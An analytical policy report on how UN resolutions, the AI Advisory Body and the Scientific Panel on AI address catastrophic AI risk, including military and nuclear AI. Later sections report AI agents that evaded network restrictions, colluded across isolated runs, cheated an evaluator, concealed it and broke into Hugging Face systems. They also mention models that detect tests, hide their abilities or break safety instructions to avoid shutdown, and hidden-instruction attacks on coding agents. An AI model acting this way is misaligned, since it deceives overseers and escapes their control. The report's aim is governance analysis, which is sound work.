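Resolution 79/325, as adopted, gives neither the Scientific Panel nor the Global Dialogue a specific mandate to look at catastrophic risk, though it doesn't bar either from doing so. The paragraph on the Dialogue lists seven subjects, and catastrophic risk could be discussed under two of them, "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI systems and "robust human oversight". The others include human rights, open-source software, and gaps in skills and computing power. The stated purpose of all these discussions is to help AI contribute to the Sustainable Development Goals and to close digital divides.

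An early outline of the Panel's mandate was more ambitious. In February 2025 the two ambassadors who led the negotiations circulated the United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025), which drew together points from their first consultations with member states. Under this outline the Panel would "conduct horizon scanning" to see where the technology was heading and offer "early warnings on rapidly evolving AI technologies". It would also assess AI's capabilities, as well as its opportunities, impacts and risks. The Dialogue could suggest subjects for the Panel to study.

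A duty to give early warnings would have been more useful for catastrophic risk than an extra adjective in the preamble. Governments would want to hear about loss of control or an AI-assisted biological attack before it happens, when there may be little published research to summarise. A panel with an explicit duty to warn would also have had to explain itself if it gave no warning.

The zero draft followed on 19 March. The International Chamber of Commerce, a business organisation, reproduced the draft's paragraph on the Panel's mandate in its comments (ICC, 2025). The drafters had kept "capabilities" but replaced the early warnings with "timely and adaptive outputs that address rapid advancements in the field". The paragraph also tasked the Panel with identifying gaps in countries' capacity and biases in AI models.

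The second revision of the General Assembly draft, issued on 4 June, no longer mentioned "capabilities" either. It said the Panel would issue assessments "synthesizing and analyzing existing research", and the third and fourth revisions and the adopted text repeat this almost unchanged. The adopted text adds only that the assessments must be "evidence-based", a phrase restored in the third revision.

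The cut may make little difference in practice. The Panel can issue thematic briefs whenever it considers them necessary, including on a danger that is still emerging, but it is not required to address such dangers. Because the Panel reviews existing research, it must also wait for others to do that research, which is a handicap in a field where the leading companies know things about their models that they have not published.

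The drafts do not show that any government wanted the Panel to keep quiet about danger. They do not record which delegation asked for which change, and the elements paper was, in its own words, not "necessarily" a proposal for the language of the resolution. Delegations may also have cut text for brevity. CADE's *Second revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* noted that the June draft had fewer details about both bodies than earlier versions. By then delegations had been through the zero draft five times and the first revision three times, according to the timetable in the United Nations' *AI Panel and Dialogue*, and negotiators often cut disputed detail to reach agreement.

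Public criticism at the time did not focus on catastrophe either. Two weeks after the second revision, Global Partners Digital, a group that campaigns for human rights online, published *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025). The group was concerned about whether the new bodies would still support transparent, effective AI governance based on human rights.

Negotiators tightened the limit to non-military AI with each new draft of the General Assembly resolution on the Scientific Panel on AI. The elements paper contains no such limit. The second revision mentions the non-military domain only in describing the scope of the Compact. The third, of 24 June, focuses the resolution itself on non-military AI and reuses the phrase "does not touch" from China's resolution of the year before. Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* identified this as one of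 the additions. Three weeks later, the fourth revision extended the limit to "the activities of the Panel and the Dialogue", and that wording remained.

The last step mattered because it applied the limit to the Panel's own activities. A resolution can be about civilian AI and still leave the experts it creates free to follow evidence beyond civilian uses. After this change, the Panel's members no longer had a clear right to examine, for example, what happens when an army adopts a civilian model that has shown signs of evading human control. Again, the drafts do not identify who wanted the change.

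The Assembly left the experts on the Scientific Panel on AI to choose which risks to study, so who selects those experts matters for catastrophic risk. Negotiators changed the selection method repeatedly. Under the zero draft, according to CADE's *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue*, the Secretary-General would have appointed a committee of 20 experts to define the Panel's research areas and oversee everything it published. A second committee of 40, elected by the Assembly, would have contributed. The first revision replaced this with a single panel of 40 and an independent appointment committee, according to CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue*. States would have elected half of the appointment committee, and the Secretary-General would have chosen the other half. In the final version, the Secretary-General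 recommends 40 names and the Assembly appoints them. Member states therefore make the final decision on the Panel's membership, but not on its findings.

The Assembly adopted the resolution in August 2025. *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*, a United Nations summary, reports remarks from two delegates who welcomed it. Iraq's delegate, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of developing countries, stressed fair access to AI and help with building capacity. Denmark's delegate, speaking for the European Union, was pleased with the consensus and emphasised the Panel's scientific independence. The summary attributes no remark about catastrophic harm to either delegate.

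### The consensus breaks down

The agreement on the Panel lasted less than six months. In February 2026 the Assembly appointed the Panel's 40 members by 117 votes to 2, Shorouk News reported in *الموافقة على لجنة أممية لبحث تأثير الذكاء الاصطناعي رغم اعتراض أمريكا*. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China.

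Lauren Lovelace, a counsellor at the US mission, told the Assembly that the Panel was a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and objected to how the UN had selected its members. Inquirer quoted her as saying that the United States "will not cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian governments might influence. Her complaint was about who should govern AI, so milder or stronger language about risk would not have resolved it.

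A wider split followed over a Russian draft, which the Second Committee approved on 24 November, according to 72news.ru's *Комитет ГА ООН одобрил российскую резолюцию об искусственном интеллекте* (2026). The draft's title suggests that it is meant to support the work of the Panel and the Dialogue. Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored it. *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, gives the vote as 79 in favour and 57 against, with 42 abstentions, citing Dmitry Chumakov, Russia's deputy ambassador to the UN. Brazil, China and India voted for the draft, as did Egypt, Iran and Qatar, according to Nakanune.ru's *Комитет ООН поддержал российскую резолюцию по регулированию ИИ* (2026).

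That is 58% of the votes cast for or against, but only 79 of the UN's 193 members. The four earlier resolutions on AI had passed without a vote.

Russian reports give a fair idea of the content of the draft's 13 paragraphs. The draft excludes military uses from its scope. It affirms the UN's central role in discussing AI, calls for developing countries to have broader access to the technology, and opposes what Sputnik describes as monopolisation by a small group of countries and corporations. Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН* quotes a sentence stating that states must respect, protect and promote human rights throughout the life cycle of AI systems. That is nearly the wording of paragraph 5 of the American-led resolution 78/265, so Western governments had already accepted the language of at least part of the draft.

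None of these reports mentions a passage on catastrophic risk, loss of control or dangerous capabilities. The danger they mention is the concentration of AI in the hands of a few companies and states. Judging by them, the draft would not get past general wording on the test. It supports the two UN bodies most likely to take up catastrophic risk, but its supporters seem to have voted for it mainly for other reasons.

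The Russian press gives Russia's account of the opponents' reasons. Chumakov said that Western governments used "various pretexts" to delay important decisions, and that the main points of dispute were technology sharing and development assistance. CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026) adds the language against monopolies as another point of dispute. Parts of this account are plausible, because the United States had already rejected the Panel in February and its companies would be the first target of any rule on sharing technology.

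Europe's position is more surprising at first, because European governments had welcomed the Panel in 2025 and voted for its members in February 2026. Their opposition to a resolution that supports the Panel by name probably reflects an objection to the sponsor, or to the paragraphs on technology and monopoly, not a change of mind about the Panel. If so, the vote is weak evidence of how many governments want the UN to deal with catastrophic AI risk. It does suggest that the next text on the subject will be harder to pass by consensus, even if its wording on risk is just as mild.

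The full Assembly was due to take up the draft in December 2026.

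## Which AI risks have already received specific wording at the UN?

The General Assembly has named a catastrophic risk from AI in a resolution about nuclear weapons. Its civilian AI resolutions exclude military uses, which the First Committee handles. The First Committee's texts are more specific about what could go wrong, and they cover autonomous weapons, AI in the command of nuclear weapons, and military AI in general. According to the Stockholm research institute SIPRI, governments used to approach military AI through the debate on autonomous weapons, but since 2023 they have paid increasing attention to it as a separate subject.

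### AI in the command of nuclear weapons

States use nuclear command, control and communications systems to watch for attacks, plan, make decisions about nuclear weapons and pass on orders. AI could be used at any of these stages. For example, software might interpret satellite data and alert an officer to an incoming missile. Mennesson and Harjani (2026) point out in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* that developers have little data for training or testing such software, so a system that did well in simulations could still raise a false alarm in a real crisis. An officer under pressure might trust the system too much, and its speed would leave people less time to deliberate.

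On 1 December 2025 the Assembly adopted a Mexican-led resolution on this danger, the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), better known as resolution 80/23. In the preamble, the Assembly expresses concern that flawed or misleading AI outputs could have "serious and catastrophic outcomes", such as the accidental or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Four operative paragraphs follow:

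1. The Assembly "demands" that, until states have eliminated all nuclear weapons, "human control and oversight is maintained" over these command systems, including those that use AI.
2. It urges nuclear-weapon states to adopt and publish policies affirming that the systems will stay under human control and "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". It also urges them to inform relevant forums about these measures, but voluntarily and "without prejudice to national security".
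3. It stresses the urgent need for common understandings and confidence-building measures, which states should develop in existing disarmament bodies and treaty meetings.
4. It puts the subject on the agenda of its 2026 session.

On the five-step test, the preamble names a catastrophic risk and paragraph 4 promises a process. Paragraph 2 has most parts of an operative provision: an actor (the nuclear-weapon states), a duty (to adopt and publish a policy) and a loose trigger (a state's use of AI in these systems). It has no check, because reporting is voluntary and nobody may inspect. Paragraph 1 has the strongest verb, but that doesn't make it binding, and it does not state who must maintain the control, though the answer is obvious.

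The promised process is limited to a place on an agenda, which paragraph 4 guarantees. Mexico's delegate told the First Committee that the draft proposed no new mechanism and had no budgetary implications, according to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025).

### Who opposed it, and why

The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) shows that no nuclear-armed state voted in favour. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against, as did Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. China, India and Pakistan abstained.

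In its *Explanation of vote* (2025), France, speaking also for Britain and the United States, objected that the draft did not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits of AI, and repeated the three governments' long-standing commitment to human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Russia's delegate called the initiative premature because governments had not agreed on what "artificial intelligence" or "human control" meant, and said that such discussions belonged primarily among nuclear-armed states. Mennesson and Harjani report that Pakistan thought the text did not account for risks outside command systems or for differences in how nuclear states manage and disclose their practices.

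The complaint about benefits does not fully explain a vote against, since Australia also wanted more about opportunities and voted in favour, while Japan had a similar concern and abstained. Mennesson and Harjani suggest that the nuclear powers wanted to guard against the expectations that even a non-binding resolution can create. This explanation fits the votes better, though it is inferred from them. *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), from the Indian think tank ORF, finds that rivalry, uneven commitments and the divide between nuclear and non-nuclear states limit the resolution.

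Some supporters had doubts too. Switzerland voted for the resolution but abstained on the preambular paragraph containing the word "catastrophic". Its delegate said the phrasing might overstate the risks by implying that AI errors could directly cause nuclear incidents, according to another automatic transcript, the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025). Egypt's delegate regretted that the sponsors had given up much of their ambition in search of agreement, yet the nuclear-weapon states still did not support the resolution.

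The reported follow-up in 2026 consists of statements. The review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty was an obvious place for the common understandings in paragraph 3, but it ended in May without consensus, according to Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026). In October, India told the First Committee that humans should make the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026). On 4 December the 75 parties to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which bans these weapons for its members, warned of AI in nuclear command and called on nuclear-armed states to ensure human control. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the meeting, according to The Straits Times' *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of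 all weapons*.

### Autonomous weapons

Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without human intervention. A soldier might launch a drone that searches an area and strikes any vehicle matching a stored profile. The soldier might not know which vehicle it would hit, or when. *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (News, 2026) explains that not every military drone is autonomous and that some autonomous weapons don't use AI. The laws of war already apply to autonomous weapons, but no treaty deals with them specifically.

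The First Committee approved its first resolution on lethal autonomous weapons in November 2023. According to the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, the text expresses concern about an arms race, a lower threshold for conflict, and the spread of the weapons to armed groups. It also asks the Secretary-General for a report on governments' views. The resolution covers specific harms but does not describe a catastrophe, so it counts as general wording with a promised process.

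In December 2025 the Assembly went further, calling on the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons to complete the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiations". The vote was 164 to 6, with 7 abstentions. The United States, which had not opposed the 2023 text, voted against this one, as did Russia and Israel.

The Convention is a 1980 treaty with 128 parties, and its protocols restrict weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its parties decide by consensus, so a single government can block a new rule. Guterres had wanted a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons concluded by the end of 2026.

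In October 2026, 163 states backed a First Committee resolution on autonomous weapons that, in the Red Cross's description, called for negotiations on an instrument. The Convention's parties then met in Geneva for their review conference, which ended without a binding agreement. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed formal negotiations on a binding text. Around 100 countries supported binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which cites Reuters. Russia's procedural objections also forced the cancellation of several formal meetings, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). In 2023, Russia had objected to the Assembly's resolution, arguing that it would undermine work under the Convention.

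The conference ended on 21 November with a compromise under which a group of governmental experts has two years to develop an instrument and will recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said a binding instrument was still possible, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The Red Cross called the outcome a missed opportunity.

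UN talks on rules for AI weapons are continuing, with 2028 as the target for finishing an instrument. The Russian news site 72news.ru wrongly reported that the UN had put off the discussion until then. The parties did postpone the decision on whether the instrument will be binding. The General Assembly can still take up the subject in the meantime.

The First Committee approved its first resolution on military AI in general in 2024, with American support. A year later the United States voted against the successor text, resolution 80/58, objecting to a "global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology" (quoted in Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). The resolution passed anyway and led to a three-day exchange of views in Geneva in June 2026. This was the first such gathering under UN auspices, according to *UN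 Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026).

The table compares the first resolution on each subject, with the votes in the First Committee.

| Subject and year | For | Against | Abstaining | What could go wrong | Result on the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons, 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | Arms race, lower threshold for conflict, spread to armed groups | General wording, promised process |
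| Military AI in general, 2024 | 165 | 2 | 6 | Arms race, miscalculation, escalation | General wording, promised process |
| AI in nuclear command, 2025 | 115 | 8 | 44 | Accidental or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons | Named catastrophic risk, promised process |

The text that went furthest had about 50 fewer votes in favour than either of the others.

### Why these risks were easier to write down

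Part of the explanation is that nuclear command systems and weapons are identifiable objects, which gave the drafters something definite to write about. They mostly belong to states, which UN resolutions normally address. Using them also involves a decision to launch or fire, and a text can require that a person make that decision.

The sponsors of resolution 80/23 also did not need to persuade anyone that nuclear war would be a catastrophe. The Assembly had linked preventing it to "the survival of humankind" in 1978, and the resolution's preamble refers to that passage. The sponsors only had to add that AI could make an accidental nuclear war more likely. A government could accept this without taking a position on whether AI systems might escape human control.

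Procedure also helped, because the First Committee is used to voting. In 2025 it adopted 63 drafts, 49 of them by recorded vote, so a sponsor could keep a sentence that the nuclear powers disliked and still win. The negotiators of the civilian AI resolutions sought consensus, which gives every objection more weight. Consensus failed on the Russian draft in November 2026. (EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), citing a UN press release, reports 47 abstentions on that draft, not the 42 that Sputnik gave.) Some of the difference between military and civilian wording may therefore come from how the committees work rather than from the risks themselves.

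All five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers have affirmed the principle of human control over nuclear weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*. Yet four of them voted against the resolution and China abstained, so a clear system, addressee and decision were not enough to win their support. Clear wording makes a duty easier to draft, but it also shows who has to carry it out, and those governments may then object. None of the 118 states in favour has nuclear weapons, so the duty would not fall on them.

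It is also unclear what human control over nuclear weapons requires. The United States and China agreed in 2024 to keep human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons". Resolution 80/23 covers the whole command system, including the early-warning and planning software that feeds into the decision. A president who ordered a launch because an AI system had falsely reported an attack would arguably satisfy the 2024 statement. Whether that would count as "human control and oversight" under the resolution depends on definitions that nobody has agreed on. Russia's objection about definitions therefore had some substance, though it may also have been convenient. Switzerland, which voted the other way, also said that the text did not address what human control requires in the nuclear field.

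Autonomous weapons raise a similar difficulty, because two drones of the same model may look identical while only one waits for a person to approve each strike. A News notes that public information does not always establish how far people were involved in an attack. Winning nearly all the votes in the Assembly could not turn the wording into a treaty, because the states that resist binding rules can block them under the Convention.

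Loss of control of a civilian model would be harder to put into specific wording in each of these respects. An agent that has copied itself to outside servers has no fixed location and no military purpose, and the underlying model may also be answering customers' emails in many countries. A drafter would have to define the system by what it can do. The Seoul ministers attempted roughly this with their thresholds before the plan lapsed.

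The duty would also fall largely on companies, which do not vote in the General Assembly. A UN text would normally ask governments to regulate the developers in their territory, so countries would have to pass laws before the text changed what those developers do. There may also be no single moment comparable to a launch, because people could lose control of a model after developers train it, release it, connect it to other systems or leave it running. A drafter could still choose one decision to regulate, such as whether to keep running a model that has evaded shutdown in a test.

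Governments might accept checks on civilian AI developers more readily than checks on their own arsenals, because they already inspect private companies that make medicines or aircraft. Nuclear-armed states are consistently reluctant to disclose details of their command systems and are unlikely to admit foreign inspectors to them.

They might still refuse, because the American objection to resolution 80/58 was to central control over AI as a technology, which applies at least as well to a civilian model as to a weapon. A majority in the Assembly could probably adopt a sentence on loss of control as specific as the one on nuclear command. The governments of the countries with the leading AI companies could then vote against it or ignore it, much as the nuclear powers could in 2025.

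## What have the UN's expert bodies concluded about catastrophic risk?

Experts who advise the UN have written about catastrophic AI risk more directly than its member states have. In July 2026 the Scientific Panel warned that the gap between AI's capabilities and people's ability to manage its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". In September it published a brief on humans losing control of AI agents, prompted by an incident at OpenAI. Neither document includes an estimate of how likely a catastrophe is, and the Panel is not allowed to tell governments what to do about one. An earlier group of UN advisers was free to make recommendations, but critics thought it played down the danger.

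### The Advisory Body

Guterres convened the High-level Advisory Body on AI in 2023 to analyse how the world should govern AI and to recommend changes. It published an interim report that December and a final one in September 2024.

The Body took comments between its two reports. In *Input to UN Interim Report on Governing AI for Humanity*, Saad (2024) wrote for 17 signatories at Oxford, most of them at its Global Priorities Institute, and at New York University. They said the Body had mentioned existential risk only briefly, as something that worries people, and had also noted the debate over whether to assess such threats at all. Saad wrote that readers could take this as "inviting doubt about whether this threat is to be taken seriously".

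The signatories asked the Body to state that many experts expect AI to threaten humanity's existence in the coming decades, and to study the risk in a "deep dive". They also asked it to adopt the precautionary principle as a guiding principle. Their wording, borrowed from the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, was that scientific uncertainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective prevention when the possible damage is serious or irreversible.

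Their most concrete suggestion was that states rehearse crises, such as an AI system copying itself to other data centres, and commit in advance to how they would respond if AI passed certain thresholds of capability or computing power. The responses might include a coordinated pause in development. Such a commitment would have an actor, a duty and a trigger, so it would need only a way to check compliance to count as an operative provision.

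*Governing AI for Humanity*, the final report of the UN's AI Advisory Body, restates the five guiding principles of the interim report, which do not include the precautionary principle. The risks listed in its opening summary include bias, surveillance, disinformation, energy use and autonomous weapons, but not human extinction. The closest it comes to this is acknowledging that nobody understands AI's inner workings well enough to fully control its outputs or predict its evolution.

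The members may have disagreed. They described the report as a "majority consensus" that no member had to endorse in full, and a disputed danger is easy to leave out of such a text. The signatories were also not a cross-section of expert opinion, since several study existential risk professionally.

The Advisory Body's lasting contribution was to propose the two institutions that now exist, the Panel and the Dialogue. It wanted the Panel to publish an annual report, quarterly digests on AI and development, and ad hoc reports on emerging issues, "in particular, the emergence of new risks". It also proposed that governments and others meet twice a year, with one meeting focused mainly on opportunities and the other on risks. States could use these meetings to voluntarily share information about AI incidents that had overwhelmed their own agencies. The Assembly instead created a Dialogue that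 meets once a year, so risks have no session of their own. The proposed ad hoc reports became the Panel's thematic briefs.

### The Panel's first report

The General Assembly appointed the 40 members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in February 2026, over American opposition. They come from 37 countries, and only the United States, China and Germany have two members each. The panel had a few months to produce its first report, according to Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026). The same source lists the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network, a foundation, as donors.

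The United Nations published their *Preliminary Report* on 1 July, five days before the Global Dialogue first met. Much of the case for concern in it rests on how fast AI has improved:

| Measure | Earlier figure | Latest figure in the report |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam, very hard questions in many subjects | 8% | 45%, 16 months later |
| GPQA Diamond, PhD-level science questions | 36% in 2023 | About 95% |
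| FrontierMath, mathematical reasoning | 19% in January 2025 | 88% in 2026 |
| CyberGym, reproducing known software flaws | 22.6% a year earlier | 83.1% |
| Security fixes in the Firefox browser | 20 to 30 a month in 2025 | 423 in April 2026 |

The Panel also cites a study in which the length of software tasks that leading AI systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. It contrasts this progress with the small number of people who control it. The United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters, and China has 15%. Private firms produced 91% of notable models in 2025.

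The sentence with "catastrophic outcomes" is in the executive summary. The members do not define the phrase or give its probability. Their first example is malicious use by novices, in areas from fraud and financial manipulation to biotechnology. A novice could cause a catastrophe with a virus by any definition researchers use, but not by committing fraud, so it is unclear from the example what scale of harm the members had in mind. They do not mention human extinction.

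The Preliminary Report is more careful about biological weapons in its body. It says AI is progressively lowering the expertise needed to develop and deploy bioengineered agents, but lists the subject among the gaps in the evidence because the extent of the risk, and the conditions under which it could lead to a deliberate pandemic, "remain poorly understood".

The evidence on cyberattacks is firmer. An AI model found a flaw that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The Panel points out that both attackers and defenders can use this skill. In other tests, attackers got AI coding agents to run malicious commands in up to 84% of attempts by hiding instructions in material the agents read.

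The mandate's limit to non-military matters also affects misuse, because the members read it as excluding chemical and biological risks that concern the military domain. They may therefore study a terrorist who uses an AI model to make a virus, but apparently not a government weapons programme that does the same.

The Panel uses stronger language about loss of control. It writes that as people give AI systems more freedom to act, the risk of losing control of one or more agents "grows significantly", and that current oversight cannot adequately manage it. It reasons that developers judge whether a model is safe mainly by testing it, but some models can recognise a test and behave differently during it. A model that hid its abilities or intentions could then pass, misleading the people who rely on the result. In laboratory settings, AI systems have already broken their safety instructions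 to avoid being shut down.

The Panel also considers that faster AI progress would make people more likely to lose control of systems that might eventually outsmart them. AI developers reportedly use AI to write 75% of their new code, and some forecasters expect this to accelerate progress. The Panel reports this forecast without adopting it outright.

### Acting before the evidence is complete

The Panel writes that governments face an "evidence dilemma". They need evidence to make good decisions about AI, but by the time they have it, it may be too late to act. Suppose a ministry is deciding whether to require safety tests for AI agents. If it waits until an agent has caused a disaster, it will have strong evidence, but the rule will come too late to prevent the harm. If it acts now, it may burden companies with the wrong tests, or with tests for a danger that never appears.

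The Preliminary Report calls the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable". It suggests ways to shorten the wait for evidence, such as tests that are harder to memorise, methods for examining what happens inside a model, and monitoring after release. It does not say how much evidence is enough, which is the harder part of the dilemma and mostly a matter of values.

The Panel's report takes the dilemma from the *International AI Safety Report*, which Bengio chairs, and he also co-chairs the Panel. The two reports are therefore not fully independent, and a government should not count them as two separate verdicts. But the Panel includes experts from Russia, Iran, China and the United States, so "broad consensus" among its members that reliable methods of controlling highly autonomous AI are lacking is harder to dismiss as one camp's opinion.

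It is difficult to tell how broad that consensus is on any particular point. The Panel's task includes recording disagreement among scientists, and it does this well on economics. It reports forecasts ranging from a productivity gain of under 1% over ten years to a scenario in which output rises roughly tenfold, and explains that experts disagree mostly about how labour markets would absorb AI. It gives no such range for loss of control and does not set out the views of researchers who think the danger is remote. Under a general disclaimer, no member has to endorse every point, so a reader cannot tell whether all 40 members or a bare majority supported the sentence about catastrophic outcomes.

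### What Bengio said and what the Panel wrote

The most widely quoted warning from the launch comes from the press release of the United Nations (2026), not the report. In it, Bengio said that science "currently cannot guarantee" that AI "will not cause catastrophic harm" as its capabilities increase, "either on its own or due to malicious users". The report's text, which the members agreed on, makes the narrower claim that there are "no scientific guarantees that AI agents will not violate instructions".

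Bengio's remark concerns the worst consequences, while the agreed sentence concerns a behaviour that might or might not lead to them. An agent that deletes the wrong file, for example, has violated an instruction without causing a catastrophe. UN News' *‘The science is here’* attributed the remark to Bengio, but Reuters' *Unchecked AI may pose catastrophic risks, warns UN panel preliminary report* (2026) attributed the warning to the Panel as a whole. Anyone who quotes the remark in a negotiation as the finding of 40 experts can easily be rebutted.

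The remark is also weaker than it sounds. Science cannot guarantee that a new pandemic will not start next year, and the lack of a guarantee does not establish how likely one is. The reason Bengio gave, growing evidence that AI systems deceive people, is a stronger point. Engineers who cannot rule out an accident can normally estimate its probability through testing, but that estimate becomes unreliable if the system can deceive its testers.

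His co-chair, the Philippine journalist Maria Ressa, went further in the same press release, calling the risks to "our species" too high. Nothing in the report supports a claim about the species as a whole, so this too is a personal view.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July the members announced plans for briefs on subjects such as the environment, child safety and financial markets. The list was open-ended but did not include loss of control. The members chose that subject after OpenAI disclosed in July that its AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data.

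The agents were taking part in cybersecurity training and tests between May and July 2026. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, they got around network restrictions, passed messages between runs that should have been isolated, cheated an evaluator, tried to conceal this, and broke into parts of both companies' systems. No person directed the individual steps. dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance* reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

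The known damage was small. According to Scientific American, Hugging Face reported access to several credentials and a limited set of internal datasets, but had found no sign that anyone had altered its public models. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot".

The Panel's brief, dated 21 September, relies on a distinction between two kinds of failure, which Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* quotes at length. Some systems fail because they lack knowledge or misread a request, and developers can often fix this by making them more competent. Others are competent but work towards a goal that conflicts with what their users want, which researchers call misalignment. Making these systems more competent can make matters worse, because they get better at pursuing the wrong goal. The Panel puts the OpenAI agents in the second group. They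 got out of the test environment as part of an attempt to cheat on an evaluation and conceal the evidence, which no developer had asked them to do.

The Panel is not reassured that people stopped the agents. In its UN press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), Bengio names three conditions for loss of control: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. All three were present in this case, outside a laboratory. More capable agents might find more loopholes and hide their activity better.

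The Panel defines loss of control as people being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. The incident arguably met that definition for a time, but it would not meet the stricter one in the *International AI Safety Report*, which requires control to be very hard to regain. The Panel distinguishes the incident from possible future ones. It does not predict a severe loss of control or estimate when one might happen, and it refuses to treat that uncertainty as a sign that people will stay in control.

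The brief reviews options from fields such as aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity, including incident reports, independent scrutiny and several layers of safeguards, but makes no recommendations. Its strongest case is for international reporting, because no single company or country sees enough incidents to spot every pattern, and failures can cross borders. The Panel also raises the possibility that AI safety is becoming a question of "collective security" as well as of how companies govern themselves.

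Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, object to the Panel's whole approach. They ask why it chose this incident over all others. They argue that it has treated a company's failure of oversight as a technical problem and sidelined legal liability, which they say already works as a remedy. They also call the Panel opaque.

They are right that the choice of case matters. A panel that began with a harmful welfare algorithm would have drawn governments' attention elsewhere. But the Panel also identifies the company's failures in network isolation, credential handling, monitoring and response, and the press release describes neglected cybersecurity practice as the "immediate lesson". The two explanations are also compatible. OpenAI could have contained its agents better, but it would still need to explain why they tried to cheat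 and hide it, a question a court could leave unanswered and still hold the company liable.

The Panel worked from the two companies' disclosures, wider research and an investigation by METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models. Another weakness is that this evidence depended on what the companies chose to publish and on the access METR obtained. If the next incident happens at a company that discloses nothing, the Panel may have no evidence to assess.

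### Could the Panel recommend a limit?

The Panel's mandate is to inform policy without prescribing it, so it could not write a sentence such as "States should prohibit models that pass this test". It could still report a finding such as "In tests, models above this level helped novices complete most of the steps needed to make a pathogen", and governments would see from it where they might set a limit.

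In climate policy, the governments that made the Paris Agreement chose its temperature limits, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change describes what happens below and above them. The Advisory Body named that panel as a precedent for the AI panel, which could likewise compare several possible thresholds and leave the choice to governments. As a start, the AI panel has noted that companies define their own risk thresholds without standardised evaluation or outside verification. It is also ready to take on tasks that member states set, so governments could ask for such a comparison.

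The members have not followed the rule strictly in any case. The Preliminary Report states that "Legal incentives are needed for companies to develop safer systems". It also calls for frameworks for liability, oversight and incident reporting that would keep society from building and deploying systems "with a potential for catastrophic harm". Read literally, this proposes a limit, but it does not specify which systems have that potential, which may be why it passed.

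Explicitly recommending a threshold would probably damage the Panel's scientific standing. Any threshold depends partly on how much risk people will accept in return for AI's benefits, and scientists have no special authority on that question. The 40 members would also find it harder to agree. Governments that disliked the threshold could use it as a reason to reject the Panel's findings, and the United States had already accused the Panel of overreach before it had published anything. The Assembly appoints members for three-year terms, so displeased governments would soon have a chance to replace them.

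However, avoiding recommendations has not kept the Panel out of controversy. Tucker and colleagues criticised the brief for steering policy through its choice of case and its framing, although it recommended nothing. The Advisory Body did make recommendations, and the Assembly largely took them up. But those were for new institutions, which governments can create without giving up much, whereas the United States and China would give up a great deal by accepting a limit on AI models.

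Others can make the recommendation instead. On the day the brief came out, 22 countries adopted a declaration that AI "must remain under human direction, insight and control". dpa-AFX reports that Guterres noted a call for states to explore an international institution that would set standards, enable verification and convene governments "when capability thresholds are crossed". Bengio can also speak for himself, as he has to the Security Council, but the Reuters report suggests that people will often mistake his views for the Panel's.

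The Panel's mandate allows it to do considerably more than it has. Without prescribing anything, it could estimate the probability of a severe loss of control, publish the range of its members' estimates, or specify which test results would suggest that the danger is more or less likely. Its first comprehensive report is due in 2027.

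## What do UN officials and meeting chairs say in their own texts?

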